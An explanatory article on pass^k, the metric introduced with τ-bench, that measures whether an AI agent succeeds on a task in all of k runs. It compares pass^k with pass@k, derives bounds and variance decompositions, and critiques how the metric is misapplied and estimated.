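# Pass^k and other metrics that require an AI agent to succeed in every run

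## How agent benchmarks work and why τ-bench introduced pass^k

Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") measures how consistently an AI agent succeeds. It is the probability that the agent completes the same task in all of k independent runs, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. When k is 1, pass^k is the ordinary success rate. When k is 8, the agent has to succeed in all eight runs, so an agent that usually but not always gets a task right scores well below its success rate.

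Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, together with a benchmark for customer-service agents. They worked at Sierra, a company that builds conversational agents, and released the first version of the paper in June 2024. The name τ-bench is short for "tool-agent-user".

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold or harness, that turns some of that text into actions. The harness gives the model instructions and a list of tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "cancel a reservation". When the model writes a call to a tool, the harness executes it and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. This loop repeats until the job ends or the agent reaches a limit. An agent's score always measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic explained in *Demystifying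 evals for AI agents* (January 2026).

An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks. Each task is a fixed problem with a starting state, an instruction and a test of success. A run, which papers also call a "trial", "rollout" or "attempt", is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start. The grader is the program or model that determines whether a run succeeded. It can check what the agent wrote or what the agent changed, and these may not match. In an example from Anthropic, an agent may say at the end of a conversation that it has booked a flight, but the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database.

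Most agent benchmarks before τ-bench supplied all the necessary information at the start, let the agent work alone, and typically reported average performance. Sierra's *𝜏-Bench*, the blog post that announced the benchmark, describes both shortcomings. A deployed agent has to get the facts from a customer over several exchanges while following the company's rules, and it has to do so consistently over millions of conversations.

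τ-bench therefore simulates two businesses. The retail domain has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and 115 tasks. The airline domain has 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks, with more intricate rules about baggage, refunds and payment. These are small numbers of tasks for a benchmark. Yao and colleagues chose to spend their effort on checking each task carefully and running it many times.

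### One retail task from start to finish

Every task includes an instruction that the agent never sees. In one retail task, the instruction describes a customer called Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She is supposed to make both requests together. If the shop can grant only one, she prefers the one that saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

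The simulated user is a language model (gpt-4-0613 in the original experiments) that plays the customer. At each turn it receives this instruction and the conversation so far, and writes the customer's next message. It cannot see the agent's tool calls.

The agent instead receives the shop's policy document as its instructions, along with fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database. It can read or change the database only through those tools. Under the retail policy, a customer can exchange items only from an order with the status "delivered", and each delivered order allows only one return or exchange. The tools enforce some rules. For example, a call with a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile returns an error. Other rules appear only in the policy document, and the agent has to apply them itself.

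A successful run goes roughly as follows. The agent establishes who the customer is, looks up her order and finds that the water bottle cost $54.04. It searches the product listings for cheaper pet beds and chairs and works out that the exchange would save $41.64. The order allows a return or an exchange but not both, so the agent tells her both figures. She picks the return. The agent asks her to confirm, then calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. Once she has nothing more to ask, the simulated user sends a stop signal and the grader takes over.

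The grader makes two checks, and a run must pass both to succeed, with no partial credit. The first compares the final database with the one correct final state, which here differs from the starting state by exactly one return. The second searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The conversation can take any course, and the agent can look up any information. An agent fails if it exchanges the chair and the bed, or if it returns the bottle correctly but never mentions the $41.64.

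This kind of grading is fast and needs no human judge, but it misses some failures. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing both checks may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent that issued the return without asking for confirmation would break the policy and still pass.

The method also depends on each task having only one correct final state. If an instruction left out the customer's preferred payment method, the simulated user might name a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and a competent agent would fail whenever the choice differed from the answer key. A metric that counts repeated successes would not distinguish this flaw from inconsistency in the agent. To remove ambiguities, each instruction was drafted, tested with an agent based on gpt-4-turbo, and revised repeatedly after a review of the conversation. Every retail task was run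 more than 40 times with gpt-4-turbo, and those with zero or low success were inspected. Some errors remained, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

### Why runs of the same task differ

Each tool in τ-bench is an ordinary Python function, and the same call on the same data always has the same result. The database's starting state, the policy and the customer's instruction also stay fixed from run to run, so all the variation comes from the two language models.

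A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature governs how the software picks one. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws one at random according to the probabilities. Yao and colleagues ran the agents at temperature 0 and the simulated user at temperature 1. The user therefore phrases the request differently each time, and may volunteer a detail in one run that the agent has to ask for in another. The agent's replies change in response, so after a few exchanges two runs can have little text in common, even though the user's goal is the same.

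This variation is deliberate, because real customers describe the same problem in different ways. Rerunning a task produces new wordings of the same request without anyone having to write them.

Temperature 0 does not make the agent's own output repeatable either. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), engineers at Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

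The cause is rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total of a long sum. A server that runs a language model handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer is then generated from the changed text. When the software computed each answer the same way regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

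Such small differences can grow much more in an agent run, which can involve dozens of model responses and tool results, each dependent on everything before it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the effect on coding agents, which work without a simulated user. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software bugs, for a total of 60,000 runs.

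Across ten rounds at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B in one scaffold solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. The gap between the best and worst round ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across all twelve combinations, and temperature 0 never reliably reduced it. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different strategies for the same bug.

An agent therefore has some probability p of succeeding in one run of a given task, and in general there is no yes-or-no answer to whether it "can do" the task. This probability is close to 1 for some tasks and close to 0 for others. A benchmark that runs each task once cannot distinguish a task with p = 0.95 from one with p = 0.5 where the agent happened to succeed.

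### Pass@k, the metric from code generation

Researchers had already used repeated attempts to test models on programming problems. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) presented Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python functions from short descriptions. They tested it on 164 hand-written problems, each with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a function returns the right results. They measured pass@k ("pass at k"), a metric from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks.

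With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one attempt was correct for 70.2% of the problems. The higher number is useful in practice if someone can find the correct attempt. Unit tests make this possible, because a programmer can generate many versions, run the tests on all of them and keep one that passes. Chen and colleagues therefore interpret pass@k as the score of the best of k attempts, chosen by an oracle that already has the unit tests.

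Most of the gain from extra attempts depended on the oracle, which used the tests to choose among them. A version of Codex with additional training solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% when the tests chose among 100 attempts. It solved 44.5% when the attempt with the highest average probability per token, as assigned by the model, was chosen instead.

A model can raise its pass@k by becoming less consistent, because the metric counts only whether at least one of the k attempts works, and more varied attempts make that more likely. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied.

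Customer service has no comparable way to pick the good attempt. τ-bench can grade an attempt by comparing the final database with a correct one prepared in advance. A company whose agent is serving a real customer has no such reference, and by the time anyone notices a mistake, the agent may already have cancelled the order or charged the card. Yao and colleagues did not test methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, reasoning that a real agent has only one chance to serve the user. For the same reason, pass@k is a poor guide to such an agent. A correct cancellation for one customer on Tuesday does not help another whose wrong flight was cancelled on Monday.

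### How pass^k is defined

For settings of this kind Yao and colleagues proposed counting a task as solved only when every attempt succeeds. Let a benchmark have N tasks, and let p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_N be the per-task success probabilities of one agent. Independent runs that all start afresh multiply their probabilities, so the chance that k runs of the first task all succeed is p₁ to the power k. Pass^k is the average of these powers:

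pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_N^k) / N

The corresponding formula for pass@k replaces each p^k with 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. At k = 1, both formulas give the average single-run success rate. As k increases, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

Anthropic illustrates the fall with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time: the chance of three successes in three runs is 0.75³, or about 42%. That calculation holds for a single task, or for a benchmark on which the agent has the same success probability everywhere. Real tasks vary widely. Chen and colleagues print three of their programming problems with the probability that one attempt by Codex passes the tests, and the values are 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Treating these three as a tiny benchmark shows how far apart the two metrics can move:

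| Chance of success in one run | At least one success in 8 runs | Success in all 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 43.0% |
| 0.17 | 77.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.005 | 3.9% | under 0.1% |
| Average: 35.8% | pass@8: 60.5% | pass^8: 14.3% |

Nearly all of the 14.3% comes from the first problem. Pass^k raises each task's success probability to the power k and then averages the results, and the order matters. Raising the overall success rate of 35.8% to the eighth power would give about 0.03%, which is too low by a factor of several hundred.

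In practice nobody can observe p directly, so researchers estimate both metrics from the number of successes in a limited number of runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues computed both pass@k and pass^k for their coding agents. DeepSWE-preview, in the scaffold its developers had used for training, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). The stronger model Devstral-2, in a different scaffold, averaged 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. A stable average can therefore hide a good deal of inconsistency. Across ten rounds, these agents' overall scores moved by only a few points, because a task lost in one round tended to be offset by another gained.

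Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents whose users expect correct behaviour every time. Either metric can suit the same coding agent, depending on how it is used. Pass@k fits a programmer who can test ten proposed repairs overnight, while pass^k is closer to the needs of a company that lets the agent install its repairs without review.

### The first results

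Yao and colleagues tested twelve models in 2024. Most of the agents used function calling, a feature by which a model produces tool calls in a fixed format that it has learned in training. The exception was Llama 3, which wrote its reasoning and its tool calls as plain text. Each run allowed at most 30 actions by the agent, counting both tool calls and messages to the customer, and the main scores rest on at least three runs per task. The following scores are a selection from Yao and colleagues:

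| Model | Retail, pass^1 | Airline, pass^1 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| gpt-4-turbo | 57.7% | 32.4% |
| claude-3-opus | 44.2% | 34.7% |
| mistral-large | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| gemini-1.5-pro | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.8% | 14.4% |

The best agent, based on gpt-4o, completed about 60% of the retail tasks and about a third of the airline tasks, averaging 48.2% with the two domains weighted equally. The τ-bench paper also plots pass^k against k for five of the models, using repeated runs of the retail tasks. All five models' scores fell as k increased, and gpt-4o dropped from above 60% at k = 1 to below 25% at k = 8.

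Sierra explained this result as a 25% chance that the agent would resolve eight cases of the same issue with different customers. This explanation is helpful but needs two qualifications. The 25% is an average over 115 tasks, so the chance for any particular issue may be far higher or close to zero. Also, the eight "different customers" were the same simulated person with the same order history, who worded the request differently each time. Differences between real customers, such as a different order or a missing account, would correspond to different tasks in τ-bench, so pass^8 does not cover them.

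The original scores are now out of date. Less than a year after the release, Sierra reported that the best models were scoring above 80% on single runs in retail but still struggled to repeat their successes. It also noted that Anthropic had begun to discuss pass^k in the documents that accompany its models. A successor, Sierra's *𝜏²-bench*, dropped the assumption that the agent has full control over its environment, and the later version in Harbor's *tau3-bench* listing contains 375 tasks in four domains.

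### How the agent failed

Yao and colleagues took one gpt-4o run of each of the 115 retail tasks and examined the failures by hand to find their causes. The agent succeeded on 75 tasks, or 65.2%, four percentage points above its average in the main results. Of the 40 failures, 36 were the agent's mistakes, and four were caused by a typing error or an ambiguity in the benchmark's customer instructions, which the researchers then corrected.

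Wrong arguments and wrong information accounted for 20 of the 36 failures. In these runs the agent usually chose the right kind of action but got the details wrong. One customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably powered by an AC adapter rather than a battery or USB. Only one lamp in the inventory fit that description, and the agent failed to find it. In other runs it gave the customer the wrong total price or left out a tracking number she had asked for. Weaker models made cruder errors of this kind, such as calling tools with order, product or user numbers that did not exist. The gpt-3.5-turbo agent with function calling made 2.08 such calls per task, compared with 0.46 for the gpt-4o agent.

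Nine failures were wrong decisions, in which the agent took a type of action that the policy ruled out or that defeated the customer's purpose. In one case, a customer asked to exchange two items from the same order. The policy warns that the exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent must collect all the items before calling it. The agent exchanged the first item straight away, which used up the only exchange and made it impossible to exchange the second. Such an error also shows why a second attempt has little value in this setting.

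Yao and colleagues tested how much the agents relied on the policy by removing it from their instructions. In retail, where most rules match common sense, gpt-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, but in the airline domain it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The researchers concluded that many of the retail successes came from intuitive use of the tools, with little help from the written rules. The airline score for gpt-3.5-turbo hardly changed, from 10.8% to 9.6%, which suggests that it had made little use of the airline rules.

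In the last seven failures, the agent completed only part of the request. In one, a customer wanted to correct a wrong address in all of her orders, and the agent stopped after checking one order. Retail tasks that required more database changes were generally harder for both gpt-4-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo.

The simulated customer can cause a failure by forgetting its instruction or inventing facts, but the τ-bench paper found this to be rare in the airline domain. It tested four ways of producing the customer's messages and, across 50 failed runs for each, attributed between 2% and 4% of the failures to the simulated customer and at least 88% to the agent. By that count, variation in the customer's wording mostly exposed weaknesses in the agent. The retail breakdown, however, uses only one run per task, so it shows which kinds of mistake gpt-4o made but not which tasks the model failed every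 time and which it failed only occasionally.

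## What the fall from pass^1 to pass^k says about individual tasks

Repeated runs can separate the tasks an agent always fails from those it fails occasionally. The pass^k curve shows part of this even without per-task results, because how fast it falls depends on whether the agent fails occasionally on every task or every time on a few.

### Pass^k as a moment

An agent has some probability of success on each task in a benchmark, and these probabilities form a distribution across the tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) base their analysis of agent metrics on this distribution in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. In one of their examples, the agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on 75% of the tasks and 0.8 on the other 25%. Pass^1 is the average, 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

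In statistics, the k-th moment of a distribution is the average of the k-th powers of its values. Pass^k is the average of p^k over the tasks, so it is the k-th moment of the distribution of per-task success probabilities. The first moment is the ordinary average. The second also depends on how spread out the values are, and higher moments depend more and more on the largest values. In the example, pass^2 is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 19%, and pass^8 is 4.2%, almost all of which comes from the easier quarter of the tasks.

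"Easier" here means easier for this agent. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, another agent may do better or worse on the same task, and a different mix of tasks also changes the distribution. The curve therefore describes a particular agent on a particular benchmark.

The moment formula also requires that, for a given task and a fixed set-up, the runs are independent and have the same success probability. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows that reports pass^k from eight runs of each of 25 tasks, gives this as the condition for treating the score as the chance that k new runs all succeed. The condition would fail if, for example, the provider updated the model halfway through the runs.

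This independence holds only once the task is fixed. To an observer who does not know which task the agent is working on, two runs of the same task look correlated, because a success in one is evidence that the task is easy, which makes a success in the other more likely.

### Three agents that all score 60%

The following three imaginary agents have the same average success rate:

| Success probability in one run | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
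|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 60% | 36% | 13.0% | 1.7% |
| 90% on half the tasks, 30% on the other half | 60% | 45% | 33.2% | 21.5% |
| 100% on 60% of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A benchmark that runs each task once would give all three about 60%. The first agent, which can be called uniform, is capable of every task but has less than a 1 in 50 chance of completing a given task eight times in a row. The last one, an all-or-nothing agent, is perfectly consistent. A company could give it the 60% of requests that it always handles and leave the rest to staff, provided that someone can tell the two groups apart in advance. To improve, the uniform agent has to make fewer slips, while the all-or-nothing agent has to learn to do tasks it cannot do at all.

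Some real agents are nearly all-or-nothing. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) evaluates a data-processing system three times with each of three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system passed 65 tasks in every run, failed 28 in every run and had mixed results on seven. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2, it had the same outcome in all three runs on 78% to 79% of the tasks. Three runs are too few to prove that the system never fails a task, but a uniform agent with a similar average would have had mixed results on most of the tasks.

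### Why the average to the power k is only a lower bound

In the table, the uniform agent has the lowest pass^k in every column after the first. More generally, the uniform agent has the lowest pass^k of all agents with the same average success rate.

To prove it, let m be the average success rate. The claim is that pass^k is at least m^k. Start with a single task with success probability p and factor the difference between the two powers:

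p^k − m^k = (p − m) × (p^(k−1) + p^(k−2)·m + … + m^(k−1))

The second bracket has k terms. If p is larger than m, each term is at least m^(k−1), so the right-hand side is at least k·m^(k−1)·(p − m). If p is smaller than m, each term is at most m^(k−1), but the factor p − m is negative, so the right-hand side is again at least k·m^(k−1)·(p − m). In both cases:

p^k ≥ m^k + k·m^(k−1)·(p − m)

When we average both sides over all tasks, the left side becomes pass^k. On the right, p − m averages to zero because m is the average of the p values, so only m^k remains. Pass^k is therefore at least m^k, and for k of 2 or more, the two are equal only if every task has the same success probability. This inequality is a special case of Jensen's inequality, which applies to any curve that bends upwards.

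Pass^k also cannot exceed pass^1, because raising a probability to a higher power never increases it. The two are equal only if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task. A pass^1 of 60% is therefore compatible with any pass^8 from 1.7% to 60%.

For gpt-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks, the lower bound on pass^8 is 0.612 to the eighth power, or 2.0%. Yao and colleagues measured just under 25%, about twelve times as much. An agent with the same success rate on every task would need a rate of 84% to reach 25%. Gpt-4o averaged only 61%, so it must have been much more dependable on some tasks than on others.

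The measured pass^8 is an average over tasks, so it also limits how many of them gpt-4o can solve reliably. A task with a success probability of at least 95% has a pass^8 of at least 0.95^8, or 66%, so such tasks can make up at most 38% of the retail set. In the repeated runs that Yao and colleagues used to check the retail tasks, gpt-4-turbo's measured success rates varied widely from task to task.

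Two of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested also scored well above the bound. DeepSWE-preview's measured pass^5 was 15.5%, against a bound of 0.5%, and Devstral-2's was 49.1%, against a bound of 10.3%. Bjarnason and colleagues treat the drop from pass^1 to pass^5 as a sign of how much these agents depend on chance, but the drop is far smaller than it would be if chance affected every task equally.

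### The first drop: variance between tasks and within them

The second point on the curve already gives a measure of how much the tasks differ. The variance of the success probabilities is the average squared distance from their mean, and it equals the second moment minus the square of the first:

variance between tasks = pass^2 − (pass^1)²

For the three agents in the table, the variance is 0, 0.09 and 0.24. The middle agent's standard deviation is therefore 0.3, which matches its success rate on every task being exactly 30 percentage points above or below the average of 60%.

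The difference pass^1 − pass^2 is the average of p × (1 − p), which is the variance of a single result within a task. It is also half the chance that two runs of the same task have different outcomes, so it measures inconsistency directly, while a low pass^k on its own can come from an agent that is consistently bad. This within-task variance and the variance of p across tasks add up to m × (1 − m), the total variance of a single pass-or-fail result on a randomly chosen task.

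Two runs per task are enough to calculate the variance between tasks and the variance within them. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* reports two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The runs scored 70.6% and 72.8%, an average of 71.7%, and 66.4% of the tasks passed both times. The variance between tasks is 0.664 − 0.717², or about 0.150, and the variance within tasks is 0.717 − 0.664, or 0.053. Differences between tasks therefore account for about 74% of the total variance. The outcome changed between runs on 53 tasks, or 10.6%. If the agent had the same 71.7% chance of passing every task, the outcome would have changed on about 41%.

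The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the ICC alongside accuracy. It argues that, at least when choosing a component for a larger agent system, an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also improves.

A developer who follows that rule can reject a better agent. Suppose the developer replaces the all-or-nothing agent with one that succeeds 95% of the time on every task. The ICC falls from 1 to 0 because the success rate no longer differs between tasks, yet the average rises from 60% to 95% and pass^8 rises from 60% to 66%. The ICC also depends on the choice of tasks. If an agent usually succeeds on a benchmark, adding a group of impossible tasks can raise its ICC even though the agent hasn't changed. The within-task variance,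 which the same paper recommends reporting, is easier to interpret as a measure of inconsistency.

### The chance of another success

The ratio pass^(k+1) / pass^k is the chance that the agent succeeds again on a randomly chosen task after succeeding on it k times. For the uniform agent, this chance is always 60%. For the agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 30% of the time on the other half, it rises from 60% before any successes to 75% after one, 84% after two and 88% after three.

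The change comes from selection, because requiring another success removes more of the hard tasks than of the easy ones. After one success, three quarters of the remaining cases belong to the easier half. The agent learns nothing between runs, since each starts afresh.

Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, proves the corresponding result for failures, as part of a study of what it costs to let an agent retry a task until it succeeds. After each failed attempt, the average success probability of the tasks still unsolved falls by their variance divided by their average chance of failure. The same argument with success and failure exchanged gives the rule for pass^k:

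new success rate = old success rate + variance / old success rate

Here all three quantities refer to the tasks on which the agent has succeeded in every run so far. For the agent in the example, the first step gives 0.6 + 0.09 / 0.6 = 0.75. Since a variance cannot be negative, the chance of another success never falls as k grows, and it stays the same only if the remaining tasks all have the same success probability.

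Plotting pass^k on a logarithmic scale gives a simple check on published curves. A uniform agent's curve is a straight line, and any other agent's curve flattens towards the right. A measured curve that gets steeper therefore has some other cause, such as sampling error or runs that influenced each other.

### Where the curve levels off

As k grows, p^k shrinks towards zero if p is below 1 and stays at 1 if p is exactly 1. For very large k, pass^k therefore levels off at the share of tasks that the agent never fails. For the all-or-nothing agent, pass^k is 60% at every k.

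As k grows, pass^k falls toward the share of tasks that the agent would never fail, so every measured value is an upper limit on that share, apart from sampling error. For gpt-4o on the retail tasks, the share must have been below 25%. It is much harder to tell how far below, because over a few runs a task with a 99% chance of success looks almost the same as one the agent never fails. The agent has a 92% chance of passing such a task eight times in a row, but only a 37% chance of passing it a hundred times in a row.

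A pass^k curve can therefore look flat while it is still falling toward zero. In a toy model by Milletarì and Kundu, the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so pass^k is 1/(k + 1). It falls only from 11.1% at k = 8 to 10.0% at k = 9, which makes the curve seem to settle near 10%.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) analyses the equivalent problem for pass@k. For large k, the share of tasks with no success yet depends on how many tasks have a success probability close to zero. If success probabilities follow a power law near zero, this share shrinks as a power of k, much more slowly than the exponential decline for a single task. By the same argument, pass^k at large k depends almost entirely on the tasks that the agent nearly always completes.

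A common description of pass@k and pass^k leaves out this levelling off. According to Anthropic, pass@k approaches 100% by k = 10 while pass^k falls to 0%. That is roughly right for an agent with a 75% success rate on every task, whose pass^10 is 5.6%. But Anthropic also notes that success rates differ between tasks, with perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. On a benchmark of just those two tasks, pass^10 would be 17.5%.

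### Pass@k comes from the same moments

Pass@k and pass^k can look like separate measurements, one optimistic and one pessimistic. In fact, each curve determines the other. The chance that at least one of two runs succeeds is the chance for the first plus the chance for the second, minus the chance that both succeed, which would otherwise count twice:

pass@2 = 2·pass^1 − pass^2

For the runs of Qwen3.7 Max, this gives 2 × 71.7% − 66.4% = 77.0%, which matches the share of tasks that LayerLens reports as passed at least once. Larger values of k need more terms. For example, pass@3 = 3·pass^1 − 3·pass^2 + pass^3. The general formula comes from multiplying out 1 − (1 − p)^k and averaging over the tasks.

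For a given average success rate, differences between tasks lower pass@2 and raise pass^2. Huang compares two benchmarks on which an agent averages 50%. On one, every task has a success probability of 0.5, so pass@2 is 75% and pass^2 is 25%. On the other, half the tasks have a probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, so pass@2 is 59% and pass^2 is 41%. Each metric changes by 16 percentage points because the variance between tasks on the second benchmark is 0.16. An agent whose failures are concentrated on some tasks therefore gains less from a retry, and loses less when it has to succeed twice, than one with the same average whose failures are spread evenly.

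The relationship makes it possible to recover pass^k from papers that report only pass@k. Huang reanalyses four published runs of OpenHands, a coding agent that in this case used GPT-5, on each task of SWE-bench Verified. The pass@k column below is from Huang, and the other two follow from it:

| k | pass@k | pass^k | pass^k for a uniform agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 53.3% | 35.6% |
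| 3 | 68.5% | 49.3% | 21.3% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 46.2% | 12.7% |

The conversion magnifies rounding errors, so the pass^4 of 46.2% could be off by up to 0.75 points. Even so, the agent's success rate clearly varies widely between tasks. The chance that the next run succeeds is 89% after one success on a task, but only 16% after one failure. This is why retries raised the average cost per completed task in Huang's analysis, from $0.70 with one attempt to $1.32 with up to four. The later attempts went mostly to tasks that the agent rarely completes.

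Four points on the curve also limit the points that follow. The chance of another success never falls as successes accumulate, so holding the ratio between the last two points constant, at about 94%, gives a lower bound for pass^8. Leaving sampling error aside, pass^8 for this agent should lie between roughly a third and 46%. The average alone would allow anything from 1.6% to 59.7%.

### How 97% and 34% became a test result

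The most common mistake with pass^k is to calculate it from an average success rate. This can make an illustration look like evidence, as with a pair of numbers that has circulated since 2025.

*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary agent that rebooks flights with a success rate of 70%. The agent's pass@3 is about 97%, and its pass^3 is 0.7³, or 34.3%. Schmid defines pass^k as the success rate to the power k, without averaging over tasks, which is correct for a single task with a known success probability.

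Digital Applied's *Building an AI Agent Evaluation Pipeline* (June 2026), a guide for companies, repeats the example and credits Schmid. It explains that the numbers come from a formula, but adds that they hold for any agent with the same success rate per run. This is wrong when the success rate is an average over different tasks.

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, August 2026) proposes a common interface for testing agents. To argue against pass@k, it says that "empirical testing reveals" that an agent might score 97% on pass@3 and about 34% on pass^3, and it takes the 63-point gap as a sign that current methods overestimate reliability. Its source is the Digital Applied guide, which reports no such test.

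The numbers also appear to be calculated rather than measured. By the inequality proved above, a pass^3 of 34.3% means that the average success rate is at most 70%. The same inequality applied to failures shows that a pass@3 of 97.3% requires an average of at least 70%. The average must therefore be exactly 70%, which is possible with these values only if every task has the same success probability. The rounded values of 97% and 34% allow small differences between tasks, but a benchmark with a realistic mix of easy and hard tasks could not produce them.

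Even modest differences between tasks' success rates change pass@k and pass^k. Anthropic's two tasks with success rates of 90% and 50% also average 70%, but their pass@3 is 93.7% and their pass^3 is 42.7%. In a real example, the data-processing system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 65% of the tasks in all three runs and another 7% in one or two, so its average must have been between 67% and 70%. It passed 72% at least once, so the gap between its pass@3 and pass^3 was seven points, compared with 63 if every task had a 70% success rate.

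The calculation is correct for different requests that arrive at random. If the average success rate is 70%, the chance that three such requests all succeed is 34.3%, however the rate varies between requests. Schmid describes the number as the chance of completing three consecutive rebooking requests. But pass^3 measures the chance of completing the same task three times. The all-or-nothing agent has a 1.7% chance of completing eight randomly chosen tasks in a row, while its pass^8 is 60%. Milletarì and Kundu's general rule is to calculate the metric for each task first and then take the average.

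Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) note in *Beyond pass@1* that pass^k would equal pass@1 to the power k if runs were independent with a constant success probability, and they report systematic departures from this. A departure on a single task would be evidence against that assumption, but in an average over many tasks, differences between the tasks are enough to cause one, even if every run is independent. The paper also labels gpt-4o's 25% as pass@8, which cannot be right for an agent with a pass@1 of 61%, because extra attempts can never lower the chance of at least one success.

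### Which tasks fail, and why

A few points on the curve do not determine the whole distribution. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 36% of the tasks and succeeds 37.5% of the time on the others. Its pass^1 is 60% and its pass^2 is 45%, the same as for the agent with 90% on half the tasks and 30% on the other half, so running each task only twice would not distinguish the two. But its pass^8 is 36.0%, compared with 21.5% for the other agent, which has no tasks that it never fails.

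Even a complete curve would not show which tasks an agent is likely to fail. Pass^k is an average over tasks, so it stays the same if the success probabilities are shuffled among them. For example, two agents could each always fail 40% of a benchmark's tasks and always pass the rest. Their curves would be identical even if they had no failed tasks in common. In that case, sending each task to an agent that passes it would solve the whole benchmark, but finding this out would require the results for individual tasks.

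The same problem arises when a developer compares two versions of an agent. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model before and after additional training on 104 banking-support tasks. The average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Success rates rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28, though some of these changes were probably noise, since only 46 of the 97 were statistically significant. A company that relied on the agent for one of the tasks that had become worse could not learn this from the average or pass^k. *Bank-World* partly addresses the problem by reporting how many tasks passed in all eight runs, in some of them and in none, which separates occasional failures from constant ones.

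The curve also doesn't show why runs fail. A task with a success probability of zero may be beyond the model's ability, or it may have a wrong answer key that no agent could match. A task with a success probability of one half may depend on a calculation that the agent gets right half the time, or on a detail that the simulated user mentions in only half the conversations. In each case, either cause can produce the same value of p, and therefore the same curve. Yao and colleagues had to examine the failed runs to find out that gpt-4o often chose the right tool but filled in the wrong details.

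## Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

The formulas so far treat each task's success probability p as known. A real evaluation provides only the number of successes c in n runs of each task. Two estimators can be used to calculate pass^k from these counts, and for the same task one estimate can be more than seven times the other.

### Counting groups of runs

Suppose an agent runs a task four times, succeeds in runs 1, 2 and 3, and fails in run 4. The four runs form six pairs: 1-2, 1-3, 1-4, 2-3, 2-4 and 3-4. Both runs succeeded in three of the six pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.50.

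The general rule is the same for groups of any size. Let C(n,k) be the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. C(c,k) of these groups contain only successes, so the estimate for one task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

and it is zero if c is smaller than k. Yao and colleagues published this formula together with the metric. The benchmark's score is its average over all tasks.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true value. Each pair consists of two independent runs, so both succeed with probability p², and the expected share of successful pairs among the six is also p². Some pairs share a run, but this affects only how much the estimate varies.

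The simpler plug-in estimator raises the observed success rate to the power k, which gives (3/4)² = 0.56 in the example. This is the chance of drawing two successful runs at random when the first is put back before the second draw, so the same successful run can count twice. Milletarì and Kundu point out that reusing a run is not the same as observing a new one. The guide *Pass@k vs Pass^k* uses the plug-in estimator, so "pass^k" can refer to two different calculations.

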